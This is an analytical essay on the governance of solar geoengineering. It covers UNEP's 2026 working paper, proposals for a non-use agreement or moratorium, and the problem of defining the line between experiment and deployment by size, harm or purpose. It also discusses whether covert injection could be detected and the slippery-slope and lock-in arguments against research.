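In May 2026 UNEP published a working paper subtitled "Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution". De Richter (2026) reproduced its summary of findings in *UNEP*, a post to a geoengineering mailing list. UNEP concludes that SRM methods remain deeply uncertain and are not ready for deployment. It also calls for a comprehensive assessment of them, and for research that includes the health and social sciences and is led by more of the world's regions. It describes this research as "a limited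 scientific inquiry" that needs globally coordinated oversight. UNEP does not call for a moratorium in the summary.

Several experts thought the title of UNEP's report on SRM misrepresented its contents. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, the Ghanaian climate scientist Kwesi Quagraine distinguishes insufficient evidence to justify deployment from evidence that rules the technology out. He argues that the major scientific assessments do not rule it out, and that African researchers could lose their case for funding if the public believed they did. Janos Pasztor, a former head of the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative, objects that viability is partly a policy judgement. He also complains that UNEP's misleading headline obscured its calls for more research.

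Michael Thompson of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering welcomed the paper. He wondered whether a call for governed research could have passed UNEP's internal review without a title that ruled out deployment, but said he did not know. SRM360 quoted nobody who opposed research, but the summary of findings supports the commentators' complaint, since a reader who saw only the title could easily take the paper for an argument against further study.

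### Older and looser designs

The oldest international restriction is the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2010 decision, which invites governments to prevent geoengineering that lacks an adequate scientific basis. It covers only climate-related activities that may affect biodiversity, and it exempts "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting". Such studies must be necessary for gathering specific data and must first undergo a thorough assessment of their possible environmental impact.

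A laboratory is clearly a controlled setting, but a balloon in the stratosphere may not be. Erbach describes the decision as a de facto moratorium on outdoor activities. The parties reaffirmed the decision in November 2024, but it is not legally binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention, as Changemakr Asia points out. The convention therefore stopped applying to Make Sunsets when it moved from Mexico to the United States.

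In 2023, the Climate Overshoot Commission proposed much of what the EU advisers later recommended. This non-governmental group, chaired by former World Trade Organization head Pascal Lamy, called for a moratorium on deployment and on outdoor experiments large enough to risk significant harm across borders. It also called for more research and international talks about governance.

Parson and colleagues would do without a moratorium for now. Their alternative to the non-use agreement is a near-term pathway with five elements:

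- assess solar geoengineering alongside climate risks and other responses to them;
- distinguish the risks and governance needs of research from those of deployment;
- treat uncertainties and conflicting research results even-handedly;
- use the growing acceptance of the subject as a route to better assessment and governance;
- include more of the world in the discussion.

The fourth element is the most provocative, because Parson and colleagues hope to use normalisation, which campaigners for non-use regard as a danger in itself.

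The table compares the non-use agreement with four of the other positions.

| Position | Modelling and laboratory work | Small outdoor experiments | Large outdoor experiments | Deployment | Duration and condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use agreement | Lawful, but public funding disputed | Banned | Banned | Governments promise not to deploy | Duration left open; no condition |
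| EU scientific advisers | Allowed, with public funding | Allowed with a permit | Moratorium | Moratorium | Review every five to ten years; no stated standard of evidence |
| EU ethics group | Allowed under ethical oversight | Allowed after vetting | Moratorium | Moratorium | Regular review; proof of feasibility, need, safety and security, and a collective decision |
| Biodiversity convention | Allowed | Exempt only in a "controlled setting" | Governments invited to prevent them | Governments invited to prevent it | Until there is an adequate scientific basis and governments have considered the risks |
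| UNEP's 2023 panel | Encouraged, with voluntary codes | No agreement on rules | No ban proposed | Unwarranted at present, but no ban proposed | View may change if climate action remains insufficient |

### What the EU did with the advice

In a 2023 resolution, the European Parliament asked for more than its scientific advisers later recommended. It called on the Commission and member states to "initiate a non-use agreement at international level", as quoted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Briefing for UNEA6 Delegates on Solar Radiation Modification* (2024). By October 2025 its language was much closer to the advisers'. According to Erbach, Parliament's resolution on that year's UN climate conference called for an EU-wide moratorium on use, a global framework based on a firm stance of non-deployment, and better detection of undeclared deployment.

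The Parliament added that public funding for solar geoengineering research must not replace funding for research on mitigation and adaptation. This implies that governments may fund some of it, whereas Biermann wants them to spend nothing on the planetary methods. African governments did not make a similar shift, and all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for a non-use agreement in July 2025.

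In its April 2026 conclusions on energy and climate diplomacy, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, called for a moratorium on deployment, close monitoring of geoengineering initiatives and full application of the precautionary principle. It also said that the EU would continue to discuss international governance, including the governance of research.

Parliamentary resolutions and Council conclusions of this kind are political statements and do not make it an offence to release sulphur dioxide over Europe to cool the planet. The EU has endorsed a moratorium on deployment but would need legislation to enforce one against a private company.

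The advisers' case for publicly funded research has had less success. The EU funds a project called Co-CREATE on how to govern such research, and the European Space Agency studies the subject with satellite data and computer models. But Germany funds no solar geoengineering research. In October 2025 the French Academy of Sciences recommended a ban on deployment and opposed research specifically on solar geoengineering methods, fearing that it might normalise the idea and discourage emission cuts. A government can therefore accept the moratorium but reject the research the advisers wanted alongside it.

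### Whether precaution requires non-use

Both sides appeal to the precautionary principle, which concerns how to act when an activity may cause serious harm but the science is uncertain. In the summary of its 2026 working paper, UNEP writes that "precaution does not mean paralysis" and that precaution calls for structured deliberation, ethical safeguards and clear boundaries. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign replied that this inverts the principle, because precaution constrains dangerous activities and does not permit anyone to create a danger in order to study it.

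In the process the campaign describes, scientists first assess the possible impacts, their probability and the remaining uncertainty. Decision-makers then weigh the advantages and disadvantages of acting and not acting, aiming to reduce risk to an acceptable level. If serious and unacceptable risks remain, decision-makers may prohibit the activity without waiting for full scientific proof. The campaign would also put the burden on developers to prove that the technology was safe and governable.

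Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam who led the reply, developed the argument with other scholars in the journal *Earth System Governance* in November 2026. They argue that nobody could safely obtain evidence that the risks are acceptable, because any programme large enough to provide it would impose those risks. They conclude that precaution rules out development, outdoor experiments and deployment, but does not restrict ordinary climate research.

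The campaign cites three recent advisory opinions from international courts:

- The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2024 that states breach their duty to protect the marine environment if they disregard risks of serious harm or fail to account for them adequately.
- The International Court of Justice confirmed in July 2025 that precaution is a guiding principle, and that customary law obliges all states to prevent significant environmental harm.
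- The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. It also recognised an absolute prohibition on massive and irreversible environmental harm.

These opinions give the campaign a strong argument against deployment and a weaker one against research. A state that started injecting particles on the present evidence would struggle to show that it had adequately considered the risks. But the duties the campaign cites concern serious, significant or massive harm. Computer modelling causes no such harm, and even the ten-tonne release that Reflective proposes would have no measurable effect on the climate. To bring a small experiment under these duties, the campaign would have to show that the experiment made harmful deployment more likely, and none of the passages it cites settles that question.

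The reversed burden of proof would help the campaign most, but that rule is attributed only to the Inter-American Court. Britain, the field's main government funder, is outside that court's jurisdiction. Advisory opinions are not binding, although national courts may take them seriously. A research team might well meet the burden for a small test, for example by showing that the test's effects would disappear within a day.

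Supporters of research can use the same principle. Erbach reports their argument that stopping research would remove a possible response to dangerous warming. The campaign rejects weighing one risk against another in this way and says the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions. Wewerinke-Singh warns against "answering one experiment on the climate system with a second".

But the campaign's own second step requires decision-makers to weigh the harms of inaction. If countries don't cut emissions fast enough, those would include any harm that solar geoengineering could have prevented. These harms may still be smaller than the risks of using it, but a government can hardly assume so before comparing the two.

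UNEP's position is easier to agree with because it commits UNEP to less. UNEP asks for "clearly defined boundaries" but does not define any in its summary or say who would have to prove what before an outdoor experiment could begin. A funder could quote UNEP's remark about paralysis to support a model run, or a release of ten tonnes or 25,000 tonnes.

The precautionary principle makes more sense when applied separately to each step from modelling to deployment. Erbach describes the EU's version as requiring proof that an action does not cause significant harm. A model run would pass easily, a small release might pass after a careful assessment, and deployment would fail for now. The EU advisers reason similarly, invoking precaution against deployment while recommending public funding for research. The campaign could answer that the steps are not separate, because each one prepares for the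 next. The disagreement would then be about whether research leads to deployment, which the precautionary principle cannot settle.

### Whether a periodic review keeps deployment open

Campaigners also object to the advisers' proposal for regular reassessment. Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law said a review every five years sent "very mixed signals" about the advisers' commitment to preventing use (Euronews, *Don't mess with the sun's rays, EU scientists warn*, 2024). EnviroNews Nigeria's *Civil society groups decry recommendations to EU on Solar Radiation Modification* (2024) reported a broader concern that the recommendations could legitimise solar geoengineering and make it easier to pursue.

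Church's objection has some merit, because a company can treat a scheduled review as a deadline for having a product ready. The first review would fall between the end of 2029 and the end of 2034, counting from December 2024, and Stardust is aiming for 2030. A permanent ban might lead its investors to sell, but they might see a moratorium with a review date as a delay.

However, the advisers recommend a reassessment and do not give the moratorium an expiry date. Their wording suggests that it would continue unless governments chose to change it, and new evidence could lead governments to tighten it. UNEP's 2023 panel thought that a scientific review might rule out deployment. A non-use agreement would not necessarily be permanent either, since the proposal leaves its duration open. Governments can also renegotiate or leave a treaty even if it has no review clause.

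What happens to a moratorium if countries fail to agree matters more than whether it is reviewed. If it lapsed unless every country agreed to renew it, a single government that wanted to deploy could end it by refusing. If it continued until countries agreed to lift it, that government would have to persuade the others.

The advisers also do not say what evidence would justify lifting the moratorium, so future governments could lift it because the science had improved or because a run of hot years had alarmed them. The ethics group's demand for proof would make it harder to lift. But UNEP's panel accepts that nobody may fully know the benefits and risks without deployment. If so, governments could never have strict proof of safety in advance, and would have to keep the moratorium indefinitely or lift it on weaker evidence. They would do better to agree, before a company offers them a finished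 system, on what evidence they would accept.

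## Where an experiment becomes deployment

A moratorium that bans deployment but permits research needs a rule for telling them apart. An aircraft that releases sulphur dioxide to study droplets may carry the same equipment and fly the same route as one that releases it to cool the planet. Governments could distinguish the two by the size of the release, the harm it might do, or its purpose.

### Drawing the line by size

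*End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Parson and Keith, 2013) proposed two numerical limits, both expressed as radiative forcing. This is a change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space, measured in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, and reflective particles produce a forcing in the opposite direction.

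The upper limit would be about 0.01 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe and a full year. Scientists and governments would commit not to exceed it during the moratorium. The lower limit would be about a millionth of a watt per square metre, and valuable research below it could go ahead under modest extra rules. Researchers would announce their plans in a public register, publish all their results, and follow the same best-practice rules in every country. Keith disclosed that he was developing Harvard's SCoPEx experiment at the time, which would have fallen well below the lower limit.

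These limits can be converted to tonnes of sulphur dioxide. *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (Keith, Duren and MacMartin, 2014) describes a test in which releasing two million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, containing one million tonnes of sulphur, produces a forcing of about 0.5 watts per square metre. If forcing is proportional to the amount released, the moratorium would start at about 40,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, and the lightly regulated research would end at about 4 tonnes. These figures are rough because estimates of the effect per tonne vary by a factor of two or more.

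Parson and Keith chose the upper limit as a level at which the climate's response might be barely detectable, but the limit looks more cautious than that. According to Keith and colleagues, the sunlight that the Earth reflects varies naturally from year to year by about 0.2 watts per square metre, which is twenty times the limit. The moratorium would therefore also cover some releases whose effect on the climate is too small to detect.

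The proposal has no rule for releases between the two limits, which differ by a factor of 10,000. Parson and Keith deliberately left this range aside because they thought the two extremes needed action first and expected experiments in the middle to add little scientific value. But a year later, Keith and his colleagues held a workshop to collect plausible experiments, and several of those they later described fall in this range. So do both of Reflective's proposed releases, one of 10 tonnes (slightly above the lower limit) and one of 25,000 tonnes (somewhat below the upper limit).

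A size limit would also allow some activities that many people would want to stop. Make Sunsets' launches, which total about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, would count as small despite their purpose. Equipment tests might produce no forcing at all. For example, one proposal from the workshop would use a balloon to test a way of lifting material a kilometre into the air, with a kilogram of water instead of particles.

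Global averages can hide strong local effects too. In a large cloud-brightening test that Keith and colleagues describe, several ships would change the energy balance by 50 to 100 watts per square metre over 40,000 square kilometres of ocean, for four weeks at a time. The yearly global average would still be below Parson and Keith's upper limit. Governments would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each project or to a country's total. If it applied to each project, a country could stay under it by splitting a large programme into several smaller ones.

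### Drawing the line by expected harm

The European Commission's scientific advisers define a large experiment by its possible consequences. Their moratorium would cover experiments that carry a risk of "significant transboundary effects and harm beyond the place of intervention", as quoted by SRM360. An advantage of this definition is that a regulator could take local conditions into account, for example by treating spraying near a fishing coast more strictly than the same spraying far out at sea.

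A regulator would have to predict the harm using climate models, which are least reliable about regional changes such as rainfall, where much of the harm might occur. Checking the prediction afterwards would be almost as hard. The Royal Society thinks it might take decades to detect even a full programme's effect on surface temperature with confidence.

A harm-based rule might also permit Reflective's 25,000-tonne release, the experiment closest to deployment. Because the release should leave the climate unchanged, a research team could argue that the moratorium does not apply to it.

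The advisers apply a stricter test elsewhere in the same opinion. Their proposed treaty would exempt outdoor research that "does not pose risks of local and transboundary environmental or social harms", again as SRM360 quotes it. An experiment that might damage a nearby fishery, but nothing across a border, would fall outside the moratorium but would not qualify for the exemption. Read literally, the test would exempt hardly any outdoor experiments, because few are entirely free of risk. The permit system in the advisers' webinar slides is more workable, since it requires only "appropriate consideration" of the risks.

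The Climate Overshoot Commission's moratorium also depends on cross-border harm, not social objections. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) explains that the moratorium would apply only to activities that cause material harm, not those that people object to for symbolic reasons. All the experiments then under consideration were many orders of magnitude too small to be covered. SCoPEx's test flight over Sweden would have been exempt, although Indigenous groups opposed it. The commission left individual countries free to set tighter rules.

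### Drawing the line by purpose

Of the three approaches, only a rule based on purpose, like the one in the EU advisers' moratorium on deployment, would stop Make Sunsets. But an experiment's declared purpose can be a poor guide to what scientists learn from it. Yuri Izrael's team said it was studying stratospheric injection, but it released its particles in the lower atmosphere, and SRM360 finds that the experiment bore little resemblance to stratospheric injection. In 2011, a project called E-PEACE set out to understand how particles affect clouds over the eastern Pacific, and it provided insights into marine cloud brightening. A rule based on declared purpose would have covered Izrael's experiment but not E-PEACE, even though E-PEACE was more useful.

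A project can also have several purposes. In 2012, a project funded by a Haida village spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres of ocean west of British Columbia. It aimed to restore salmon stocks and earn carbon credits, so a regulator could have classified it as fishery management or as geoengineering. According to Parson and Keith, the project broke no international law. They think rules based on purpose are hard to enforce and would encourage researchers to conceal what they are doing. Keith and colleagues likewise warn scientists not to obscure an experiment's intent by presenting it as ordinary climate research.

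Purpose alone also sets no upper limit. A government could release two million tonnes a year for a decade and call it research.

The table applies the three rules to seven releases. The forcing figures are rough calculations from the amount released or from the area, duration and maximum local forcing that Keith and colleagues give. They are in millionths of a watt per square metre, so Parson and Keith's limits are 1 and 10,000.

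| Release | Average global forcing | Rule based on size | Rule based on harm | Rule based on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Make Sunsets launches up to 2025 | 0.03 | Permitted | Permitted | Banned |
| Reflective's 10-tonne release | 2.5 | No rule | Permitted | Permitted |
| Cloud brightening from one ship | Up to 3 | No rule | Probably permitted | Permitted |
| Stratospheric test with 500 tonnes of sulphur | 200 | No rule | Probably permitted | Permitted |
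| Cloud brightening from several ships | Up to 2,400 | No rule | Depends on the weather effects | Permitted |
| Reflective's 25,000-tonne release | 6,000 | No rule | Disputed | Permitted |
| Ten-year test of the climate's response | 500,000 | Banned | Banned | Permitted |

The EU advisers would judge deployment by its purpose and experiments by their expected harm. These criteria would stop both Make Sunsets and the ten-year test, but they leave the 25,000-tonne release in doubt. A limit on tonnage would settle that case, and regulators could check tonnage far more easily than a forecast of harm.

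### Experiments between small and large

Five of the seven releases in the table fall between Parson and Keith's limits, so the middle range is a practical problem. Redmond Roche and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Of their fourteen types of experiment, six involve stratospheric injection, five involve marine cloud brightening, and three involve thinning high or partly frozen clouds to let more heat escape to space.

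In the study, near-phase experiments could proceed under existing rules, while distant-phase ones would need a comprehensive review and new forms of governance. The study finds high scientific value in the intermediate phase, contrary to what Parson and Keith expected in 2013.

A government can use this classification to find where its rules are missing. But an experiment's phase depends partly on current law, so the same experiment could be near-phase in one country and intermediate-phase in another. Researchers would then have a reason to move to the more lenient country. Parson and Keith wanted common international rules to prevent this.

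Redmond Roche and colleagues also recommend transparency requirements and exit ramps, which are conditions agreed in advance for ending an experiment. A companion review by some of the same scientists, summarised in Geoengineering News' *Weekly Solar Geoengineering Updates* (2026), assesses past experiments on six criteria, including whether others could monitor them and whether their effects were reversible. Exit ramps and monitoring would be especially useful for intermediate experiments, because a regulator could approve one in stages without first deciding whether it was small or large.

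Scientists who study marine cloud brightening are trying to define suitable sizes for experiments themselves. Doherty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) propose a framework, and according to SilverLining's *A Framework for Sunlight Reflection Field Research*, one of its aims is for researchers to show openly that an experiment is far too small to alter weather or climate. That would put the burden of proof on the people who want to run the experiment.

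### Whether anyone can test the climate's response

Parson and Keith's upper limit and the EU advisers' moratorium would both rule out experiments large enough to change the climate measurably. A small experiment would fall far short of that. In climate models, cooling the planet by about 1 °C takes 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year for several years, according to the advisers' webinar slides. If cooling is proportional to the amount released, 10 tonnes a year would cool the planet by about 0.0000006 to 0.0000013 °C, and a single 10-tonne release would cool it by less. Cooling by 0.1 °C would take 0.8 to 1.6 million tonnes a year. Erbach's briefing uses a rule of thumb of one Pinatubo eruption a year for 1 °C, which gives nearly the same results of 0.0000006 °C for 10 tonnes and 1.7 million tonnes a year for 0.1 °C.

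Assuming that the effect is proportional to the tonnes released is good enough for these estimates. Using the same assumption to scale up from a small test to a large programme would overstate the effect, because the larger programme produces bigger droplets, which make each tonne less effective.

In 2010, the climate scientist Alan Robock, the philosopher Martin Bunzl and two colleagues argued that nobody could test stratospheric injection without full-scale implementation. One of their main reasons was the way the particles grow. An aircraft can release sulphur into clean air, and instruments can follow the new particles for a few hours. But in a real programme, fresh sulphur would enter air that already contained a cloud of particles, and much of it would make the existing particles larger. To study that, scientists would first have to create the cloud, and winds would spread it far beyond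 any test area.

Their other main reason was that natural variation would hide the effect of a small programme. The eruptions of Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009 put an estimated 1.5 and 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and neither measurably affected the climate. In the group's models, 5 million tonnes a year lowered the global temperature but also reduced summer monsoon rainfall in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than 2 billion people. Confining a test to the Arctic would not help, because the cooling would extend to about 30° north and weaken the same monsoons.

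Bunzl, quoted in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, compares geoengineering tests with medical ones. A doctor can test a vaccine on one person without endangering everyone else, but nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere". A United Nations brief (2025) likewise concludes that only some form of outdoor deployment could reveal the full range of effects.

In *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues replied that a test much smaller than a full programme could still be informative. They ran a climate model in which the sun's strength rose and fell in cycles of 2 to 64 years, to see how quickly the response would stand out from natural variation. Switching the forcing on and off makes the response easier to detect than a slow, steady increase would.

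In one modelling study, a ten-year test with about a tenth of the forcing of doubled carbon dioxide could rule out some bad surprises. It could show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the climate's response to the full forcing of that doubling was no more than 1.5 °C above the estimate. That is a loose limit, since the response in the model was 2.2 °C. Measuring the response to within 25 per cent would take several decades, even with nearly three times as much forcing as in the test, and measuring the effect on regional rainfall would take longer still.

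A short test could also give the wrong idea about rainfall. Land warms and cools faster than the ocean, and the temperature contrast between them drives the monsoons. In the model, the change in Indian rainfall for each degree of global temperature change was about six times larger in a two-year cycle than in a 64-year cycle. A ten-year test that repeatedly raised and lowered sunlight might therefore make a long, steady programme look worse for India than it would be. Evidence from volcanic eruptions has the same drawback.

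At the rate of 0.5 watts for two million tonnes, the ten-year test would need about 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. This is much less than a programme to cool by 1 °C would need, but 60 times as much as Reflective's larger experiment. MacMynowski and colleagues themselves call it "sub-scale deployment". Keith and colleagues agree that such a test may not differ meaningfully from the start of a gradual deployment. They think no rational government would try one unless some form of international governance was in place and earlier research had suggested that the benefits outweighed the side effects.

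Small experiments can still answer useful questions about particles and clouds without changing the climate. Keith and colleagues give the ozone layer as an example. Models already do fairly well at representing the large-scale winds that move ozone, and most of the uncertainty about a new type of particle comes from small-scale chemical reactions. An experiment with less than a kilogram of material could measure those reactions and improve the models' global forecasts. Small experiments work less well for marine cloud brightening, because changing a cloud's brightness can alter the winds and the surrounding clouds, so a result from one patch of sky may not hold for a whole region.

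Robock and his colleagues accept that scientists can test the first stage of particle formation on a small scale, and their opponents accept that a test of the climate's response would be a form of deployment. They disagree mainly about whether that test would have to be full-scale. MacMynowski and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, although their test would answer only some of the questions that matter. It would also be easier to stop than a full programme, because it would cool the climate by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 °C, well below the 0.4 °C at which the Royal Society expects a sudden halt to cause unusually fast warming.

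Reflective's 25,000-tonne release of sulphur dioxide would fill only part of the gap in knowledge. A programme to cool the planet by 1 °C would use several hundred times as much, so the release could not show how particles grow in the denser cloud that programme would create.

A moratorium should treat any release meant to produce a measurable change in the climate as deployment, even if its organisers call it a test, because the people living under it would bear the same risks either way. This rule would also prevent a government from avoiding the moratorium by saying that it only wanted to learn, as it could under a definition based on purpose.

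### Whether anyone would notice a breach

Wherever governments draw the line between experiment and deployment, they will want to know if somebody crosses it. In *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) concluded that small experiments with negligible effects at the surface would be easy to hide, but that outsiders would discover a programme long before it was large enough to affect the climate across borders.

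They describe two methods that civilians could use without the offender's help. Satellites already measure sulphur from individual sources on the ground, and the same instruments could detect a plume of sulphur dioxide shortly after an aircraft released it. Observers could also spot the aircraft. The EU advisers' slides cite an estimate that delivering 10 million tonnes a year would take about 100 specially designed aircraft, each carrying 25 tonnes and flying some 4,000 times a year. With the same aircraft, cooling by 0.1 °C would take about 90 to 175 flights a day, which would be very hard to hide.

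The limits that governments might adopt are much lower. One such aircraft could deliver Parson and Keith's 40,000 tonnes in less than half a year, and a single ordinary flight could carry Reflective's 10 tonnes. Observers watching for a fleet could miss both. They would not always have an unusual aircraft to look for either, because injecting at low altitude near the poles is feasible with existing aircraft (Wanser 2025, *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft*). Satellites that detect sulphur dioxide would also be of little use against Stardust's silica particle, although the aircraft delivering it would be just as visible.

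In late 2024, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was building a network of balloons as an early warning system for geoengineering, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The US is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (2024). The balloons carry instruments that measure the air directly, so they can detect smaller quantities of particles than NOAA and NASA satellites, which detect only large ones. However, a balloon samples only the air it passes through, so it is more likely to find a cloud that has spread around the world than a narrow plume from one flight.

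Better satellites may narrow the gap. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding to observe stratospheric aerosol*, used simulated observations to study how well a proposed satellite, CAIRT, could detect and measure very weak injections. It would look sideways through the atmosphere and measure the heat that gases and particles emit. But monitoring could also get worse. Reflective's *Securing continuity in climate monitoring* warns that several important monitoring systems will reach the end of their lives before their replacements are working, and that even an interruption of a few months makes it harder to separate an injection from natural variation.

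To enforce a moratorium, a government that detected particles would still have to rule out a volcano, find out who was responsible and decide what to do. Reflective proposes modelling many possible programmes in advance to identify features that distinguish injected particles from natural ones. Smith (2025) thinks that if Chile and New Zealand openly announced a field experiment, the great powers would be unlikely to respond with force and more likely to demand transparency and a chance to take part. If so, a detected breach might lead to negotiations about joining the programme, even though the moratorium's supporters wanted it stopped.

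### How easily each policy could be checked

Some parts of the non-use agreement are easy to check from public records. Patent offices publish the patents they grant, and diplomats state their positions at international meetings. Auditors could examine most public research grants, though military programmes might be secret. The dispute about which projects count as technology development would remain.

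The ban on outdoor experiments is the agreement's simplest rule but the hardest to verify. Any outdoor experiment would be a violation, so an inspector would not have to measure forcing, predict harm or ask about motives. But the inspector would first have to find the experiment, and a kilogram of particles released from a balloon would be practically invisible from a distance. Governments would depend on licences, inspections, whistleblowers and scientists' wish to publish. A company that kept its results as trade secrets would have less reason to reveal itself.

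Under a moratorium on deployment, governments may argue for years about where a large experiment becomes deployment, but they would probably notice any programme that could change the climate. They would also have time to object before it masked so much warming that stopping it would be dangerous.

A moratorium also gives researchers more reason to be open about small experiments. Under Parson and Keith's proposal, a team that registered its plans and followed the rules could continue its work. A ban would force the same team to stop, move abroad or conceal its purpose. Some secret tests would still go undetected under a moratorium, but regulators could treat an undeclared release as a violation without having to prove its purpose.

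How much a hidden test matters depends on what the policy is meant to prevent. A secret release of 10 tonnes would have no noticeable effect on the climate, so a government concerned only with deployment could tolerate missing some tests. The non-use agreement is also meant to stop countries from developing the technology. A few hidden tests could seriously undermine that aim by shortening the breakout time, which is the time a country or company would need to get the technology into working use after deciding to break the prohibition.

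The moratorium also has a weakness here, because it would leave most preparation legal and satellites would reveal a violation only when the flights began. Governments that wanted earlier warning would have to monitor the equipment too, starting with the specialised high-altitude aircraft that Gupta and colleagues suggest restricting.

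## Whether research makes deployment more likely or emission cuts weaker

A small outdoor experiment does no measurable harm to the climate, so the case for banning it depends on what the experiment might lead to. Supporters of the non-use agreement expect research to build momentum towards deployment. They also expect it to weaken emission cuts by offering hope of a substitute, an effect called mitigation deterrence or moral hazard. Harald Stelzer, of the Research Institute for Sustainability in Potsdam, treats these as separate slippery slopes that rest on different assumptions. For example, a technology could discourage emission cuts for decades even if no one ever deployed it.

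### The slippery slope and lock-in

In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Callies rejects the momentum argument. As he states it, the argument is that scientists should not research stratospheric injection because the research will lead to deployment and there are decisive moral reasons against deployment. Callies doubts both premises. Against the first, he notes that only about one in nine pharmaceutical compounds gets from research to development, and that South Africa built a working nuclear bomb but then dismantled it. On the second, he agrees that deploying now would be wrong but thinks nobody can yet say that it always would be.

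Callies's examples are less comforting than he suggests. If deployment would be a disaster, a one-in-nine chance of it is alarming. South Africa is also the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up, while nine others still have theirs. But no country has used one in war since 1945, which supports his point that a government can develop a technology without using it.

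In *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, Andow (2023) replies that the argument doesn't need deployment to be inevitable. The worry is that once a research programme is running, the people deciding on deployment will give too little attention to whether anyone has answered the moral objections. If that is a credible threat and the result could be catastrophic, precaution may justify restricting the research. This version is harder to dismiss. Evidence for or against it would include whether people in the field stop when they meet bad results or serious objections.

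In 2019 the political theorist Catriona McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, explained how momentum might build. Lock-in means that a society keeps a technology because abandoning it would cost too much, even if better options exist. She describes four feedbacks that could produce it:

- Economies of scale: research programmes are expensive to start, so funders tend to continue an existing one.
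- Learning: the existing programme improves with experience, and rivals find it harder to catch up.
- Expectations: people get used to the programme and start to treat it as normal.
- Coordination: each country's programme gives other countries a reason to speed up their own, as in a nuclear arms race.

Economies of scale and learning explain why one research programme might crowd out another, but not why anyone would deploy the result. McKinnon's explanation is that a programme must eventually test its technology by deploying it globally. That is true only if the programme continues until it has no smaller tests left to do. A government could fund modelling and small experiments, accept the remaining uncertainty, and stop.

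McKinnon says her argument does not support a moratorium on research. She wants funders and regulators to monitor all research, including modelling, continuously for signs of lock-in, and to be able to slow or close a programme quickly, for example by withdrawing money or ethical approval. She argues that a government that failed to take these precautions would wrong future people even if everything turned out well, just as a drunk driver does wrong even if nobody gets hurt. She says it is an empirical question whether the conditions for lock-in are developing.

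### Careers, institutions and investors

Andow lists several reasons other philosophers and lawyers have given for expecting research to build momentum toward deployment. Scientists want their projects to continue, people like to justify money already spent, and even safe research creates a group of experts with an interest in further development.

Some research has created demand for more. In *SAI* (2026), Alistair Duffey describes how he and his colleagues used climate models to study injection near the poles, with surprisingly good results. He then calls for much more research on the method, which he considers urgent, and Reflective, where he works, has funded eight projects on it. There are sound scientific reasons for more research, since the effects on rainfall and ozone are poorly understood. But the momentum argument also predicts that a project will end with a list of further questions.

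More worryingly, the University of Chicago's Climate Systems Engineering initiative has already funded engineering whose main use would be deployment. It paid Iris Aero, a small aerospace company, to design an aircraft for stratospheric injection, according to SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought*. The initiative's founding director, David Keith, earlier helped lead Harvard's SCoPEx.

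People depend on the technology to different degrees, depending on their work. A climate modeller can go back to studying volcanoes or ordinary warming, and several modellers in this field have published results that count against deployment, such as Robock's group's finding of weaker monsoons. An engineer who designs injection aircraft has fewer alternatives. The field is also small, and most climate scientists have no career interest in it.

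Investors depend on deployment more directly than any scientist does, because a company like Stardust can repay them only if somebody buys its system. Patents strengthen the incentive to deploy, and Erbach reports that Make Sunsets obtained one in the United States in December 2025. He also notes that scientists worry unregulated commercial development might encourage premature deployment. Philanthropists are freer to stop funding the field because they expect no financial return. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* reports that Open Philanthropy, previously a significant funder, withdrew in August 2024.

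Commercial momentum is thus the easiest kind to explain, but ending public research would do little to stop it.

### Growing familiarity

A researcher who co-wrote the 2022 article on the non-use agreement argued in 2024 that deployment could come to seem inevitable without anyone deliberately promoting it. Reports from respected scientific bodies have treated solar geoengineering as something governments can manage, which moves the discussion from whether to use it to how, when and under whose control. Climate policy already relies on models and numerical targets, and a technology meant to adjust the global temperature fits easily into that approach. Solar geoengineering would also suit politicians in rich countries who want to tell voters that they can keep their way of life.

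He cites carbon dioxide removal as a precedent. Many experts considered it undesirable or unfeasible on a large scale until after the Paris Agreement, when modellers began to rely on it in scenarios that met the temperature targets. Policymakers came to see it as necessary, despite serious doubts that it could work on the scale the models assumed. He presents the wider argument as exploratory.

The precedent of carbon removal shows that modelling a technology can make it politically respectable before it exists on any useful scale. But carbon removal had the advantage of fitting how governments count emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide removed can cancel a tonne emitted. Solar geoengineering cancels no emissions, so it would not help a country reach net zero.

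Greater familiarity with the technology has also increased opposition to it. Official support for moratoriums and bans rose along with research funding after 2020. Attitudes could still change quickly, as they did after Crutzen's 2006 article. Scientists had discouraged one another from working on geoengineering for decades, but that taboo faded within a few years of the article.

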